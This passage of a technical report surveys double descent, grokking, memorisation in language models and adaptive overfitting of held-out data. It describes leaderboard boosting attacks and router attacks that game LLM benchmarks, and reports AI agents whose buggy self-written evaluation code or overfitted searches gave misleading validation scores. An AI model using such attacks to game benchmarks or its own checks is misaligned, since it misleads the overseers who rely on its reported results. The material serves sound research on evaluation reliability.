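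Let u be the sum of the squared weights on the unused inputs. The expected squared error is

(0.1 + u) × 299/(299 − p) when p is below 299

(0.1 + u) × (1 + 300/(p − 301)) + (1 − u)(1 − 300/p) when p is above 301

| Inputs used | Fits the training data exactly | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.10 |
| 20 | No | 0.96 |
| 100 | No | 1.25 |
| 290 | No | 22.6 |
| 310 | Yes | 22.8 |
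| 600 | Yes | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.84 |

When the number of inputs, p, is near 300, very few sets of weights fit the data exactly, and those weights are usually huge. With 1,000 inputs, many sets of weights fit exactly, including some with small weights, which predict new cases much more accurately.

The largest model also reproduces the noise in all 300 training answers, but this adds only 0.04 to its expected error, because the fitted noise is spread thinly over 1,000 weights and its effects mostly cancel on a new case. Researchers call a fit benign overfitting when it matches noisy training answers exactly and still has nearly the lowest possible error. By this report's definition, such a fit is hardly overfitting, since it barely worsens predictions on new cases. In our example, only the effect of the noise is benign. Having too few cases to learn 1,000 weights adds another 0.7 to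 the expected error.

Results of this kind show that an exact fit can be harmless. Feldman objects that they don't explain why the best classifiers fit their training data exactly, because in the same settings other methods predict just as well without an exact fit. In our example, a small penalty on the weights would prevent an exact fit and slightly reduce the expected error. Feldman's long-tail theory makes the stronger claim that fitting rare cases is sometimes necessary.

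Selection on held-out data remains valid under double descent because it doesn't require error to have only one minimum. Given all the candidates in the table and enough held-out cases, we would choose the model with 1,000 inputs. But someone who adds inputs one at a time and stops when held-out error starts to rise would stop at about 20.

### Grokking and early stopping

The same mistake is possible when the candidates are successive stages of one training run. For example, we can train a small network to add on a clock with 97 hours, using half of the 9,409 possible sums for training and the other half for testing. On tasks like this, networks sometimes reach perfect training accuracy early, while held-out accuracy stays close to the 1% expected from guessing. Much later, with training accuracy still perfect, held-out accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement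 grokking.

Training accuracy is the same before and after the change, but the average memorisation score falls from about 0.99 to close to zero. The early score is high because the network would get almost any sum wrong if it hadn't trained on it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time a network takes to memorise and the time it takes to generalise.

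Early stopping ends a training run when the validation score stops improving and keeps the best model so far. Suppose a network memorises its training sums by step 1,000 and starts to generalise at step 100,000. A rule that stops after 5,000 steps without improvement would keep a model that has only memorised. The later model would have scored far better on the validation set, but the run would have ended before producing it.

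Early stopping is still often sensible. Zhang and colleagues found that it could improve an ImageNet network that had no other regularisation, though it didn't necessarily help on CIFAR-10. A flat validation score doesn't show whether it will improve later, so how long to keep training depends on the cost and on experience with similar tasks.

### Measurements on language models

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates counterfactual memorisation, a version of Feldman's score for language models. This score compares average accuracy on a passage between models trained with the passage and models trained without it. Because this takes many training runs, researchers have looked for measures that work on a single model.

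*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits, using the same code lengths as sequential scoring. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode under a reference model that approximates the source of the text, and 60 bits under the trained model, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. The reference model already captures what is generally predictable, so those 40 bits are specific to the passage.

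Researchers measured capacity by training small models on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If this holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits. One model of that size, current at the time of the study, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token, too little to memorise most of its training text.

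The exact capacity is less certain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter for its networks on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds at least 2 bits per parameter for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing language model. The figure evidently varies with the network, how it is trained and how capacity is measured.

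When Morris and colleagues switched to real text without duplicates, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. In experiments on random strings, held-out loss peaked where dataset size reached the model's capacity, which is double descent with growing data instead of a growing model. The researchers suggest that a model at capacity must share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. They call the change "grokking", although it occurs as the dataset grows rather than during training. With enough text, their models completed training passages no more often than new ones.

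These results describe the average passage in text without duplicates, and individual passages can differ greatly from that average. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, study memorisation of repeated and rare passages in the Pythia family of models. They could remove memorised passages from the final model by changing a small set of parameters. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public parameters.

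Morris and colleagues argue that such output need not prove memorisation, because people can prompt a language model into producing almost any string. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply that output is good evidence of memorisation if we compare it with a proper baseline. An earlier method counted a passage as memorised if a shorter prompt could elicit it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from the model Llama 2 13B, but the method also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

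Their own test has three steps.

1. Collect control passages that the model did not train on, matched to the training passages in source, format and length.
2. Give the model the opening of every passage, and compute the probability it assigns to the continuation.
3. Call a training passage memorised only if its probability is higher than that of nearly all the controls.

With 999 controls and a 1% limit on false claims, the passage's probability must exceed the tenth-highest probability among the controls. The limit holds if a passage the model had not seen would have the same distribution of probabilities as the controls.

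For Wikipedia articles and the model OLMo 2 32B, continuations of only 10 tokens were poor evidence of memorisation. The model reproduced 7.5% of those from its training text, but it also reproduced non-training ones about a quarter as often. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave the controls such low probabilities that a passage could count as memorised if its probability was above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage near that threshold would practically never appear in the model's output. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised passages that the model is almost certain to produce in a realistic number of attempts. They add that a model may have memorised a passage that fails the test, since another prompt might reveal it.

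*Memory Dial* (2026), the experiment most directly relevant to selection, trains language models under different amounts of pressure to memorise and reports that generalisation stays stable as the pressure increases. If so, candidates can memorise different amounts and still have almost the same held-out score, like the photograph classifier with and without its table.

Selection on held-out data acts only on predictions, so it keeps memorisation that improves them and removes memorisation that makes them worse, as when it selects five nearest neighbours over one. If memorisation does not affect the held-out score, whether the selected system has memorised is a matter of chance. Someone training on medical records or copyrighted books has to test for memorisation separately. They may also have to accept a lower held-out score to reduce memorisation, and Feldman and Zhang's results suggest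 that accuracy will fall most for the groups with the fewest training cases.

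## Reusing the same held-out data: theory

In most projects, people design new candidates after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same held-out cases. The guarantee for a fixed list of candidates does not cover this adaptive reuse.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that would have been the same whichever cases we had held out. Once earlier scores on the held-out sample have influenced a model, a different sample would have led to a different model. The model's losses on the sample are then no longer independent draws with its expected error as their mean. The model may fit chance patterns in the sample, just as it may fit chance patterns in its training data.

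This can happen even if nobody sees the held-out answers. Suppose a contest has 10,000 held-out cases with yes-or-no answers and publishes exact scores. An entrant submits random answers, then changes the answer to the first case and submits again. If the score rises by 0.01 percentage points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each case, the entrant learns every held-out answer after 10,001 submissions. The entrant has then trained on the held-out set but learned nothing about any other case.

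Rounding the scores to a tenth of a point would stop this trick, and Kaggle limits both the precision of its published scores and how often people may submit. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs only one bit of information from each score and gains its first few points much faster than this trick does.

### The boosting attack

The attack works on any two-class problem, and the attacker never has to look at the cases.

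1. Write k lists of random labels by flipping a fair coin for every case, including cases outside the held-out set.
2. Submit each list, and note whether it scores above or below 50%.
3. Reverse every label in the lists that scored below 50%.
4. Give each case the label that most of the k lists now give it, and submit the result.

With n held-out cases, the score of a random list varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 cases. Flipping every entry in the lists that score below one half makes their deviations positive, so the average score rises to 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), or 50.4% for 10,000 cases.

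The vote adds up these tiny advantages. On any one held-out case, the number of lists with the right label exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, and its standard deviation is √k/2. Dividing the first by the second shows that the average is √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations above a tie. The vote's score is therefore about

Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On fresh cases the vote scores 50%, because the attacker chose the reversals using only the held-out cases.

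The table compares the vote's score on 10,000 held-out cases with the 95% margin ε for the same number of candidates fixed in advance.

| Submissions (k) | Vote's held-out score | Excess over true accuracy | Margin for k fixed candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 5,000 | 71.4% | 21.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 78.8% | 28.8 points | 2.5 points |

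For small k, the excess is about a third of √(k/n).

Only the last submission is adaptive. The attacker wrote the first 5,000 lists before seeing any score, so the guarantee covers all of them. With 95% probability, all 5,000 scores are within 2.5 points of their true values. The attack works because each score gives a little accurate information about the held-out answers, and the vote combines the information from all 5,000.

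If a contest allowed five submissions a day, an entrant would need almost three years to make 5,000. But someone tuning a model on their own validation set has no such limit, and an automatic search can easily score thousands of candidates.

### Counting what the scores reveal

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a general bound based on description length. Suppose that everything a researcher learned from the held-out data can be written in b bits. There are at most 2ᵇ possible messages, so the researcher could have ended up with at most 2ᵇ different models. Each of these was determined before the held-out data arrived, and only the choice among them depended on the data. If any one of them would have a misleading score with probability at most β, the union bound puts the probability that the chosen model has one at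 2ᵇβ or less. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Choosing the winner from a fixed list of K candidates takes log₂ K bits, so the formula reduces to the earlier margin. The boosting attack takes one bit from each of its k scores. With 5,000 bits and 10,000 cases, the margin is 42 points, and the attack achieves about half that.

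More ordinary behaviour falls in between. Suppose a researcher tries 50 changes in sequence and keeps only those that raise the validation score. The final model depends on 50 yes-or-no answers, so the margin on 10,000 cases is 4.4 points, compared with 1.9 for 50 models fixed in advance. This margin is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller. Each change tested widens the margin, even if it helps for a good reason and causes no overfitting.

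The bound counts only information that affects the final choice, so a researcher who looks at a hundred scores and ignores them does not loosen it. In practice, it is hard to know which scores a researcher ignored.

### Choosing variables in pure noise

Researchers can overfit held-out data without trying to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who follows a sensible-looking routine on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 variables drawn from a normal distribution and a label chosen by a fair coin, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

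The analyst measures each variable's correlation with the label in the training data and again in the held-out data. A variable passes if both correlations have the same sign and are at least one standard deviation (0.01) from zero. Of the variables that pass, the analyst takes the 500 with the strongest training correlations and adds up their values, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

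This classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the held-out data, but 50% on fresh data. The agreement between the training and held-out scores would normally reassure people.

We can work out where the 63% comes from. By chance, about 32% of useless variables have correlations more than one standard deviation from zero in each dataset, and half of those that pass in both have matching signs. That leaves about 500 of the 10,000. Their held-out correlations average about 0.015 in the direction the classifier uses. Adding 500 of them puts the average total 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and Φ(0.34) is 63%. The variables have the same role as the random lists in the boosting attack.

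Cross-validating the correlations wouldn't help, as Dwork and colleagues point out, because the analyst would still use the same data to choose the variables and to score the final classifier. A third dataset would help, but the analyst would need another after every further round of choices.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' alternative, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst has full access to the training data and can ask the program for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. The program handles each question as follows.

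1. Compute the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In the pure-noise experiment, the threshold was 0.04. A useless variable's training and held-out correlations typically differ by about 0.014, so the program answers nearly all questions about single variables with the training figure. The analyst already had that figure, so they learn almost nothing about the held-out cases, and the variables they choose fit only chance patterns in the training data. When the analyst asks about the finished classifier, its training accuracy is far above its held-out accuracy, so the program returns a noisy version of the held-out accuracy,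 which is close to 50%.

In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, which allowed a true accuracy of at most about 61%. The analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout, but the reported accuracy can be wrong by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy whenever it differs from the held-out accuracy by less than that.

The noise is there to provide differential privacy, here for the held-out cases. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one case changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and colleagues show that if someone chooses a model using only the outputs of such a procedure, its held-out score is too good by ε or more with probability at most

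3 exp(−ε²n)

For 10,000 cases and ε = 0.03, that is about 1 in 2,700. It doesn't matter how the analyst uses the outputs, because anything computed from private outputs is equally private.

Privacy and short descriptions limit in different ways what an output reveals about the held-out data. A single bit can reveal one person's label, which would violate privacy, while a private answer can be very long. Dwork and colleagues cover both approaches with max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can increase the probability of any particular held-out sample. If max-information is at most b bits, a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times as likely as it would be with an independent sample.

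Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n². But to answer 1,000 questions to within 10 points with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out cases for each unit of budget, whereas 530 cases would be enough for 1,000 models fixed in advance. The experiments used weaker settings than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work at a realistic size but don't guarantee that it will.

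### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt require a leaderboard to keep an accurate estimate only of the best model's score so far, not of every submission's score. This weaker requirement avoids an obstacle identified in earlier work. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can use n held-out examples to keep every estimate accurate for many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

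Their method, the Ladder, stores the lowest loss it has reported. If a new submission's held-out loss is lower by more than a step size η, the Ladder reports the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it reports the stored loss again.

Suppose an attacker tries boosting with 10,000 cases and a step of 5 points. The first random list scores about 50%. The attacker would learn more only if another list scored above 55%, which is ten standard deviations above its mean and so practically never happens. In Blum and Hardt's test of the attack, Kaggle's method quickly lost accuracy as submissions increased, while the Ladder had only a small bias.

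The general proof counts bits. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the record can improve at most about 1/η times. To write down everything the Ladder revealed over k submissions, it is enough to say which submissions set records and what their scores were, and this takes at most

(1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits

With 5,000 submissions and a 5-point step, the total is about 410 bits instead of 5,000. The description-length bound then gives a margin of 12 points on 10,000 cases, and the step adds 5, for a worst-case error of 17 points. This is a weak guarantee, though known attacks may not come close to that error at this size. With the best choice of step, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for fixed candidates, and it grows only with a power of log k.

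*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) objects that an error of 0.01 would take about a million held-out cases, and that a contest with that many might do better to give them to the entrants for training. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, proves that n^(−1/3) is the best possible rate for any leaderboard that reports figures very close to the actual held-out scores. His "Shaky Ladder" adds random noise to both the comparisons and the reported scores, and its error shrinks as n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it would need 100,000 cases for an error of 0.01 instead of a million, while fixed candidates would need 10,000.

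The Ladder has other weaknesses. If it keeps a separate record for each account, an entrant can get a score for every submission by opening a new account each time. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that avoids this by keeping one record for each rank on the leaderboard. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack in which an entrant adds variables to a model and looks for jumps in the reported score. Each jump identifies a variable that happens to predict the held-out answers. When the answers were shuffled, all ten variables the attack selected were related to the held-out answers only by chance.

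The Ladder also gives honest entrants no credit for improvements smaller than the step. Blum and Hardt offer a version without a fixed step, which reports a new score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on the entrant's previous best. On the submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, this version's leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not significant. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so it was a better test of whether the Ladder does harm than of whether it helps.

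### Many ways to be best

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder, which could explain why benchmarks remain reliable after years of reuse. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks with several criteria that different users weight differently. A language model might set a record for mathematics, or for a mixture of mathematics and translation, without having the best overall average.

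In their setting, every model has a loss between 0 and 1 on each of d criteria. A user can request any set of weights that add up to 1, and the leaderboard has to report the lowest weighted loss among the models submitted so far. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed probability of failure, the number of test cases needed to handle k adaptive submissions grows as

- log k, if d is fixed
- √k, if d is at least some constant times log k.

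Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Reporting an accurate score for every submission also requires the √k rate in the worst case, so with enough criteria the Ladder loses its main advantage. Leaderboards that publish exact scores do worse than either rate, because their error in the boosting attack depends on k/n and the test set must therefore grow in proportion to k.

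This is because many more submissions can set a record. For example, three models might be submitted in order with losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. Under equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1. The third has an average loss of 0.5, so a leaderboard with one overall score would reveal nothing about it. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model beats both of the others by at least 0.3, and a leaderboard that serves this user has to report it.

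Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible sequence of such records the frontier capacity. With one criterion and a minimum improvement of γ, it is about 1/γ. When users can weight the criteria freely, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria d, so k submissions can all set records with a number of criteria proportional to log k. An attacker can prepare such a sequence and mix a small amount of random guessing into each submission. The attacker then learns from each report how well one guess did on the held-out cases, which the ordinary Ladder does not disclose.

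Reporting only which model is best doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker can recover scores by comparing guesses with submissions of known quality. Limiting the weights helps more. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to d, and the √k rate returns only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi get their upper bound by extending the Ladder. Their version keeps a model's results only if they beat the earlier ones by a clear margin under some allowed weighting, and it adds noise to the results it keeps.

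### Attacks on language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks using published results for each question. Their attacker picks two existing language models that tend to fail on different questions, and builds thousands of "routers" that send each question to one of the two at random. Scoring a router takes almost no computation because both models' answers are already on record. The attacker submits the routers, keeps those that receive favourable feedback, and combines them into a final router by majority vote.

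They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback reports a router's overall score only if it sets a new record. Pareto feedback reports a router's score on every task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. The researchers repeated each attack 250 times, each time splitting the questions differently into a reused set and a held-out set.

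The score gap in a trial is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score on the reused questions and the best score on the held-out ones. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap across trials. A false winner is a final router that scores at least as high as every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
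|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

On HELM Lite, each attack received the results of about 13,000 random routers under Pareto feedback, but almost never received any under scalar feedback. The 2.0-point gap under scalar feedback must therefore come mostly from sampling differences between the two sets of questions. Similar noise affects the other gaps, since the reused sets had only 204 to 2,721 questions. The difference between the Pareto and scalar columns, 4.2 points on average, is a better guide to what the richer feedback adds.

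On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback reported only about two routers per attack. A vote among so few does little more than pick the luckiest router, so the ordinary winner's curse probably explains many of the false winners under scalar feedback.

Requiring a clear margin before reporting a result reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point lowered the false-winner rate to 67% with Pareto feedback and 8% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins made the published scores less accurate again because they hid real improvements.

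The results weaken the argument that benchmarks are safe because researchers respond only to clear improvements, at least for benchmarks that publish a score for every task. They don't show that such benchmarks are misleading in practice. Real developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development. Answering that would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions.

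## How much overfitting to held-out data has been measured

The boosting attack shows how misleading a reused held-out set can become in the worst case, but measuring the effect in ordinary use requires scoring the same models on fresh cases.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test pictures for two of the most heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original procedures closely and rescored existing models on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

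The models' rankings largely held on the new pictures, and gains on the old pictures went with larger gains on the new ones, so the best models tended to lose the fewest points. If years of choosing methods by their scores on the old test sets had caused the losses, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews this literature and also takes the results to suggest that adaptive overfitting was not the main cause. The experiment can't rule out a modest amount of overfitting shared by all the models, because that would lower every score on the new pictures, just as harder pictures would.

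Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the data behind the public leaderboard and the secret data that decide the final result usually come from the same pool. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred contests. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants could adapt to the public ranking throughout each contest.

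Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit. Entrants also have a reason to distrust small gains on the public ranking, because they know a secret test set decides the prize. An automatic search keeps whatever scores best unless someone programs it to be more cautious.

### Overtuning

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studies automatic searches over a learning method's settings, such as network size or penalty strength. The search tries one setting after another, and its leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the current leader's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any leader so far.

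The validation–test gap compares two scores of one model, while overtuning compares the test scores of two models. Suppose two searches each have three successive leaders, with the same validation errors but different test errors:

| Leader | Validation error | Test error, search A | Test error, search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Second | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Third | 17% | 19% | 21% |

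Search A ends with a validation–test gap of 2 points but no overtuning. Its validation scores were too optimistic, but its last leader is also its best on the test set. Search B ends with a gap of 4 points and overtuning of 2 points, because its second leader did better on the test set than its last one.

To compare overtuning across problems, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest test improvement that any leader made over the first setting. For search B this gives 2/3. A value of 1 means the search lost all of that improvement and ended level with the first setting. A value above 1 means it ended worse than the first setting, which they call severe overtuning.

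They calculated this ratio for runs from seven published collections covering many datasets and learning methods. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a ratio below 0.1. About 10% ended no better than the first setting tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some, and in over 15% it was severe.

These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first setting's test accuracy by at least 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. The ratio is unstable or undefined for such runs because its denominator is zero or close to it. About 45% of all runs, made up of the excluded runs and a tenth of the others, ended with a test gain of less than 0.001. In many of these there may have been little to gain, because the first setting was already good. But the excluded runs also include any in which every later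 leader was worse than the first, so leaving them out can hide cases where selection lowered test accuracy as well as cases where it achieved nothing.

Noise in the test scores, by contrast, inflates measured overtuning. The measure compares the last leader with whichever leader scored best on a finite test set, and that best score is partly luck. If a search had two leaders with the same true error, the first would beat the second on the test set about half the time, and the search would wrongly appear to have passed over a better choice. This probably explains some of the mild overtuning.

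### What makes overtuning worse

Schneider and colleagues looked for causes of overtuning in 14,400 runs of random search. Each run tried 500 settings on a two-class problem, and the runs differed in the amount of data, learning method, score and validation method. The table gives odds ratios calculated from the study's fitted coefficients. A ratio above 1 means that overtuning was more likely.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by |
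|---|---|
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one 80/20 split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, instead of one split | 0.62 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

Elastic net is a linear model with a penalty on its weights, while XGBoost and CatBoost add up the predictions of many small decision trees. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Some overtuning was slightly more likely with log loss than with accuracy, but the relative amount was smaller when it occurred. Longer searches also made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off before the 500 trials ended.

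None of this overtuning comes from adaptive reuse, because random search doesn't use earlier scores to pick the next setting. The guarantee for a fixed list of candidates therefore applies, and it shows why small datasets are risky. A single 80/20 split of 500 cases leaves 100 for validation. With 500 candidate settings, the 95% margin on each accuracy is 22 points, so the guarantee is almost useless for identifying the best setting. With the same split of 5,000 cases, the margin is 7 points, which is still large compared with the differences tuning usually makes.

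Adaptive searches can also overfit because they use earlier validation scores to choose which settings to try next. Bayesian optimisation does this by modelling how the score depends on the settings. Schneider and colleagues describe a comparison by Schröder and colleagues (2025) on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation had a larger validation–test gap than random search but slightly better test performance. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap that came from selecting settings that scored well by chance, but the part that came from adapting to the validation scores could persist.

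In the data that Schneider and colleagues analysed, overtuning was slightly more likely with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but substantially smaller. One of the two Bayesian optimisation programs also had a smaller test regret than random search. Test regret is the difference in test error between the chosen setting and the best setting tried. A search that adapts to the validation scores can therefore be worth using even if it makes those scores less trustworthy, because most of what it learns from them may also hold for new cases.

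Reshuffling, which draws a new split into training and validation cases for every setting instead of reusing one split, shows even more clearly that a large gap need not mean a bad choice. When the search used a single split per setting and ROC AUC as the score, reshuffling increased the final validation–test gap by 0.055 but reduced test regret by 0.006. The gap presumably grows because the winner tends to be a setting whose own split happened to favour it. The choices probably improve because the search no longer favours settings that merely suit one unrepresentative split. Across all the conditions tested, however, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common.

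Stopping a search early reduced overtuning only a little, and can prevent the search from finding better settings. In earlier work, reserving separate cases for the final choice made results worse because it left less data for the search. In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed choosing a candidate at some percentile of the validation scores instead of the best one. This helped on noisy artificial data but was too conservative when there was less noise. Schneider and colleagues recommend cross-validation, repeated if possible, especially for small datasets. It takes more computation, but it reduced overtuning, the validation–test gap and test regret.

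### AI agents that search for hours or days

A language model agent can write new code, change the learning method, and decide how to validate the result, so it has much more freedom than a program that only tunes settings. Researchers had reported that such agents did worse on test data when they searched for longer, which looked like overfitting to the validation score.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this explanation on 30 Kaggle contests. They measured performance by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of leaderboard entries the agent would have beaten. They first reproduced the decline in a setup where each agent split the data in its own way, calculated its own validation score and reported it to the system directing the search. Test performance peaked early and then fell, with a mean percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

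They then had the system, rather than the agents, score the candidates. It set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission. It hid the labels in both parts from the agents and scored every candidate on the same cases with the same procedure. The mean percentile was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours, even though the agents had a fifth less labelled data to train on.

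When the system used the data that guided the search to choose the final submission, results kept improving as the search went on, and were nearly as good as when it used the untouched 10%. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, these results should have got steadily worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from memorising the validation data. They add that real overfitting may still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

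Their evidence against overfitting is good for searches of this length, but it is less clear which part of the old procedure made the results worse. The new procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels, and stopped agents from calculating the scores themselves. Different splits alone seem unlikely to explain a difference of 15 to 20 percentile points, since reshuffling had only a small overall effect in the tuning experiments, though the tasks there were very different. Faulty code may have mattered more. Some agents wrote evaluation programs with bugs that produced perfect validation scores, which no later candidate could beat.

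In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), also using Kaggle contests, found that the loss from choosing by validation score varied with how the search was organised. They compared the submission with the best validation score reported by the agent against the one with the best hidden test score. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when agents made many independent attempts within 24 hours, and 1.9 points when one agent worked in a single long session. They suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation code for all its attempts, which makes the scores easier to compare.

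These losses are a form of test regret. They don't show whether the validation scores were too high, and they overstate how much was avoidable, because the best test score was partly due to luck. The loss also depends on how varied the submissions are. In 14 contests, running three sessions in parallel raised the best available submission's percentile from 69.3 to 71.8. The chosen submission's percentile rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, well within the measurement uncertainty, so producing more candidates helped little without a better way to choose among them.

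*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) directly compares validation and test scores. Six agents worked on 18 machine learning research tasks, with three attempts at each task and 100 validation runs per attempt. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark's program tested the best-scoring code once at the end. The agents' average test improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is usually the distance from the worst possible score to the best. Their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average.

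That difference is between about an eighth and a third of the average test improvement, depending on the agent. Not all of it is overfitting, because Zou and colleagues ignored its direction, so a model that did better on the test set than on the validation set added to the average just as much as one that did worse. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how far the validation scores overstated the improvements. The agent with the highest average test improvement, a tree-search program called The AI Scientist v2, also had the smallest difference. Over all 324 attempts, however, Zou and colleagues found no significant correlation between the difference and the test improvement.

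### A search that learned nothing

One search by a coding agent went badly wrong. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate a language model's score on a benchmark of 107 computer tasks by running it on only 32 of them. They asked a coding agent to invent a method for picking the 32 tasks and predicting the full score from the results.

The agent had the results of six models. To validate a method, the program fitted it to five of them and measured its error in predicting the sixth, rotating through all six. The agent saw the validation error, revised its method and tried again. Aggarwal and colleagues separately tested each method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

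Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so nearly all of the apparent progress was overfitting.

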